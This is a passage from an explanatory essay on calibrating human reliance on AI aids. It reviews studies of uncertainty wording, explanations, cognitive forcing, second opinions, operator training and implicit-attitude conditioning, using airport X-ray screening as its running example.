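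The 2024 experiment on medical questions described earlier tested whether such phrases improve decisions. Its AI search engine answered half of the questions correctly. People who saw its plain answers got 64% right, and people who saw some answers open with a phrase like "I'm not sure, but" got 73%. The second group did better on questions the engine got wrong and no worse on the others, so the phrases reduced over-reliance without a matching rise in under-reliance, at least with an engine this inaccurate. But people who had no AI and could search the internet themselves got 74%, so the phrases only brought accuracy back to about the level people reached without the engine. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had a smaller effect, which was not statistically significant.

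A model's wording can't be a better guide to whether its answer is right than the model's own confidence is. Steyvers and colleagues measured how good a guide that confidence is by picking a right answer and a wrong one at random and checking which had the higher confidence. The models were more confident in the right answer 75% to 78% of the time. For people reading the models' ordinary explanations, the figure was only about 60%, where guessing would give 50%. To simulate a model with honest wording, the researchers kept only the judgements of answers whose wording happened to match the model's confidence. Readers then distinguished right answers from wrong ones better, but their own answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate. When they departed from the model's answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions. They could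 tell that an answer was doubtful but didn't know a better one, whereas the screener can open a doubtful bag.

Showing people more detail about a system's uncertainty can make them rely on it more. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, had 192 people answer eight hard medical questions with help from a language model that got four of them right. One group saw a single uncertainty score for each answer, another saw a score for each step of the reasoning, a third saw uncertain words shaded in red, and a fourth saw no scores. Shading individual words made people agree with the model more. Scores for each step made them less likely to search the internet or check the links provided. Accuracy did not reliably improve in any group.

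The method behind the shading may explain part of this. The shading shows how probable each word was when the model produced it. That probability can be split between "illness" and "disease" even when the facts are clear, and every word in a false sentence can have a high probability. Villavicencio and colleagues deliberately used common methods and did not select answers for which the scores were accurate, so their results are better evidence about current practice than about what good scores could do.

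### Explanations that make checking cheaper

Designers often add explanations hoping that users will spot bad reasoning and reject the advice. In 2021, Gagan Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's advice whether or not it was right. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) found the same with 308 people who answered difficult questions with the help of a language model. A model's explanation usually gives details that support its answer, and these can be plausible even when the answer is wrong. The experiments with placebic explanations suggest that people may also take the mere presence of an explanation as a sign of competence.

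In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that many explanations fail because checking them takes as much work as doing the task. In one earlier experiment, people judged the calories in a photograph of a meal, and the explanation listed the calories in each ingredient. Checking the total meant judging every ingredient, so it was easier to accept the answer.

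Five studies tested this idea with 731 people, who looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. In easy mazes, people followed wrong advice about as often with an explanation as without one. In harder mazes, where solving the problem alone took much more effort than checking the explanation, explanations reduced over-reliance. Explanations that were easier to understand reduced it more, and people also over-relied less when a right answer earned them more money. These studies focus on over-reliance, so they provide less evidence about whether people rejected right advice. But an easy check should help with both errors, since someone who confirms that a route reaches the exit has a good reason to take it.

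Explanations work unusually well for mazes because a route is hard to find but easy to check by tracing it. Finding a knife in an X-ray image is partly like this. If the aid outlines a suspected blade, the screener can look at that spot and see that it is a hairbrush. But if the aid marks nothing, she has to search the whole image to check the result. Outlines can therefore help screeners reject false alarms quickly, but they can't help them find knives the aid missed.

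Sources are an easier check on a chatbot than its own explanation, because they come from outside the chatbot. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, clickable sources increased reliance on right answers and reduced it on wrong ones. People also relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself, although only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers did so. But *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites evidence that citations can raise trust even when they give an answer little support. In the medical experiment, one participant assumed an answer was right if the title of a link agreed with it.

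Ordinary explanations may still help a little. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), they raised the share of correct decisions by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, without measurably reducing people's ability to override wrong advice. The odds of a correct decision rose by 16%, but the confidence interval ran from no improvement to 33%. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) proposes giving supporting explanations only when a user's trust is low. This makes sense if explanations mainly make people more likely to accept advice, but the system would need to detect low trust, and low trust may be justified.

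### Making people think first

A designer can change when and how people receive information without changing the information itself. Cognitive forcing means designing a task so that people have to think before they can accept advice. Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested it in 2021 with 199 people who had to make meals healthier by replacing an ingredient high in carbohydrates. In one design, people got the AI's advice only if they asked for it. In another, they answered before seeing the advice, and in a third, they had to wait for it to appear.

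People followed wrong advice less often with these designs than with ordinary explanations. But Vasconcelos and colleagues point out that people also followed right advice less often, and that they did best in the conditions they liked and trusted least. Buçinca's team also found that the designs helped people less if they don't enjoy thinking, even though these people might be expected to over-rely on advice the most.

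Raees and Papangelis nevertheless count cognitive forcing among the few remedies with a positive effect, along with second opinions. Zhuoran Lu, Dakuo Wang and Ming Yin tested second opinions in 2024. When people always saw a second opinion beside the AI's advice, they over-relied less but under-relied more. When they could choose whether to ask for one, over-reliance fell in some cases without a rise in under-reliance. Presumably people ask when they already have doubts, which is when a second opinion is most useful.

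In most of the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, participants gave their own answer before seeing the system's advice, which is a mild form of cognitive forcing. These experiments may therefore underestimate how much people over-rely on systems that present their advice straight away.

Delaying the aid's verdict on every bag would hold up an airport queue, and screeners would probably look for ways around the delay. Delaying only the verdicts in which the aid had low confidence would be much less disruptive. It would also direct the screener's effort to the bags where she is most likely to improve the result, but only if the aid's confidence is a good guide to its errors.

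### Experience, training and warnings

Researchers at Ulm University in Germany tested how advance information affected the trust of 47 people in a driving simulator. An automated car drove them along a motorway while they played a game on a tablet. Before the drive, about half of them learned that reflections from large white surfaces could interfere with the sensors, and practised a malfunction and the emergency mode that followed. The car later malfunctioned for some people in each group. Among these, the 11 who had not been prepared saw their average trust fall from 5.60 to 5.13, though it soon recovered. The average for the 12 who had been prepared went from 5.75 to 5.67, which was not a significant change.

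This suggests that preparation may steady trust, but it doesn't show that preparation makes trust more accurate. Someone who expects a fault on one drive in ten should hardly change her opinion of the car when one occurs. But if the preparation had given people that expectation, they would probably have trusted the car less from the start, and their initial trust was not significantly lower. They may instead have learned to excuse the fault. The groups were too small to settle this, and the researchers measured trust but not how well people supervised the car.

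Mary Dzindolet and colleagues found clearer evidence that excuses can mislead people. In their 2003 experiments with the camouflaged soldier, explaining why the aid might err raised people's trust in it and their reliance on it, even when neither was warranted. Explaining errors helps if it lets people predict the next one. If the screener learns that the aid has trouble with knives seen edge-on, she knows which bags to search, but hearing that no system is perfect only makes her more forgiving.

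Practice with errors has had uneven results:

- In 2008, Elin Bahner and colleagues trained 24 people to run a simulated process plant with an aid that diagnosed faults. Those who had met failures of the aid during training checked its diagnoses more thoroughly than those who had only heard that it could fail, but the training did not remove the risk of following a wrong diagnosis.
- In 2024, Gaole He and colleagues asked people to debug an AI system by looking for its weaknesses, in an experiment with 234 participants. They had expected this to teach people when to rely on it. Instead, people relied on it less overall, perhaps because they had seen its faults so early.
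- A 2023 tutorial by He's team, tested with 249 people, showed them that AI advice could be wrong. It also helped them judge their own ability. People who had overrated themselves came to rely on the AI more appropriately, but the tutorial may have harmed those who had underrated themselves.

A debugging exercise shows people more errors than they would normally see, and they may mistake that error rate for the usual one. A trainee who sees the aid fail on ten bags out of 20 needs to know that it fails on only five in 100 at work. Feedback on a representative set of cases avoids this problem. Such feedback helped people judge chatbots in the experiments by Jones and colleagues.

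Airports can supply some of the feedback that the job lacks. Many already add fake weapons to X-ray images of real bags and tell the screener afterwards whether she missed one. If the software sometimes added a knife that the aid leaves unmarked, she would have a reason to keep searching and would learn what kinds of knife the aid overlooks. These additions would also make the aid seem much less reliable than it is, so she would need to know its real miss rate.

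### Changing implicit attitudes

Merritt and colleagues suggested in their 2013 paper that implicit attitudes toward automation could be used to calibrate trust, but they did not test this. An airport might try it by showing new screeners pictures of their automated aid next to pleasant images, or unpleasant ones if they trusted it too much. Psychologists call this evaluative conditioning, and a 2010 meta-analysis by Wilhelm Hofmann and colleagues found that it changes liking by about half a standard deviation on average.

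Studies of racial attitudes suggest that such changes don't last. In 2014, Calvin Lai and colleagues compared 17 ways of reducing a preference for white people on the IAT, and eight worked immediately. In 2016, they tested nine methods on 6,321 students. All nine changed IAT scores immediately, but none had an effect after several hours to several days.

Even a lasting change in implicit attitudes might have little effect on behaviour. In 2019, Patrick Forscher and colleagues pooled 492 studies with 87,418 participants and found that most procedures had small effects on implicit measures. Changes in those measures did not account for changes in behaviour. People may hold weaker attitudes toward X-ray aids than toward racial groups, so conditioning could work better on attitudes toward machines. Most of the studies also consisted of a single short session, and months of daily use might change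 an attitude in a way that one session can't.

Even a lasting shift of 0.3 standard deviations in implicit attitudes would make little difference at an airport. If these attitudes affect reliance only through trust, with a weight of .14 for their effect on trust and .30 for the effect of trust on reliance, the shift would change reliance by about 0.013 standard deviations, which is too little to notice.

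Even if the effect were strong, a warmer feeling about the aid would apply equally to the bags it gets right and the bags it gets wrong. That can help a screener whose trust is too low overall, but it could not help her tell which verdicts were wrong. If the aid got worse after a software update, the feeling would not change with it.

Whether anyone should steer trust in this way is debatable. One defence is that every design creates associations, through details such as a chatbot's polite wording, a car's calm voice or the name "assistant", so designers might as well choose ones that lead to good decisions. Experienced workers also rely on feelings they can't fully justify. A screener may feel uneasy about a certain kind of bag because knives have turned up in such bags before, and it would be foolish to train her out of that association.

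But her unease comes from knives turning up in the bags, and it would fade if they stopped. An association with pleasant pictures does not depend on how well the aid performs. The philosophers Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence that exploits weaknesses in a person's decision-making. Secretly conditioning screeners would fit that definition, even if it made their trust more accurate. It would also be unfair to them, because they are held responsible for a missed knife but would not know why they had felt so sure of the aid.

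Telling people about the conditioning would remove the secrecy and might not destroy the effect, because Hofmann's team found that conditioning works better when people notice which things are paired. Employees' consent would still be doubtful, since they may not feel free to refuse. The manufacturer is a poor judge of how much trust its product deserves, so someone independent would have to decide whether to raise or lower trust. That person would need the aid's error rates for each type of weapon, and the airport could simply give those figures to the screeners instead.
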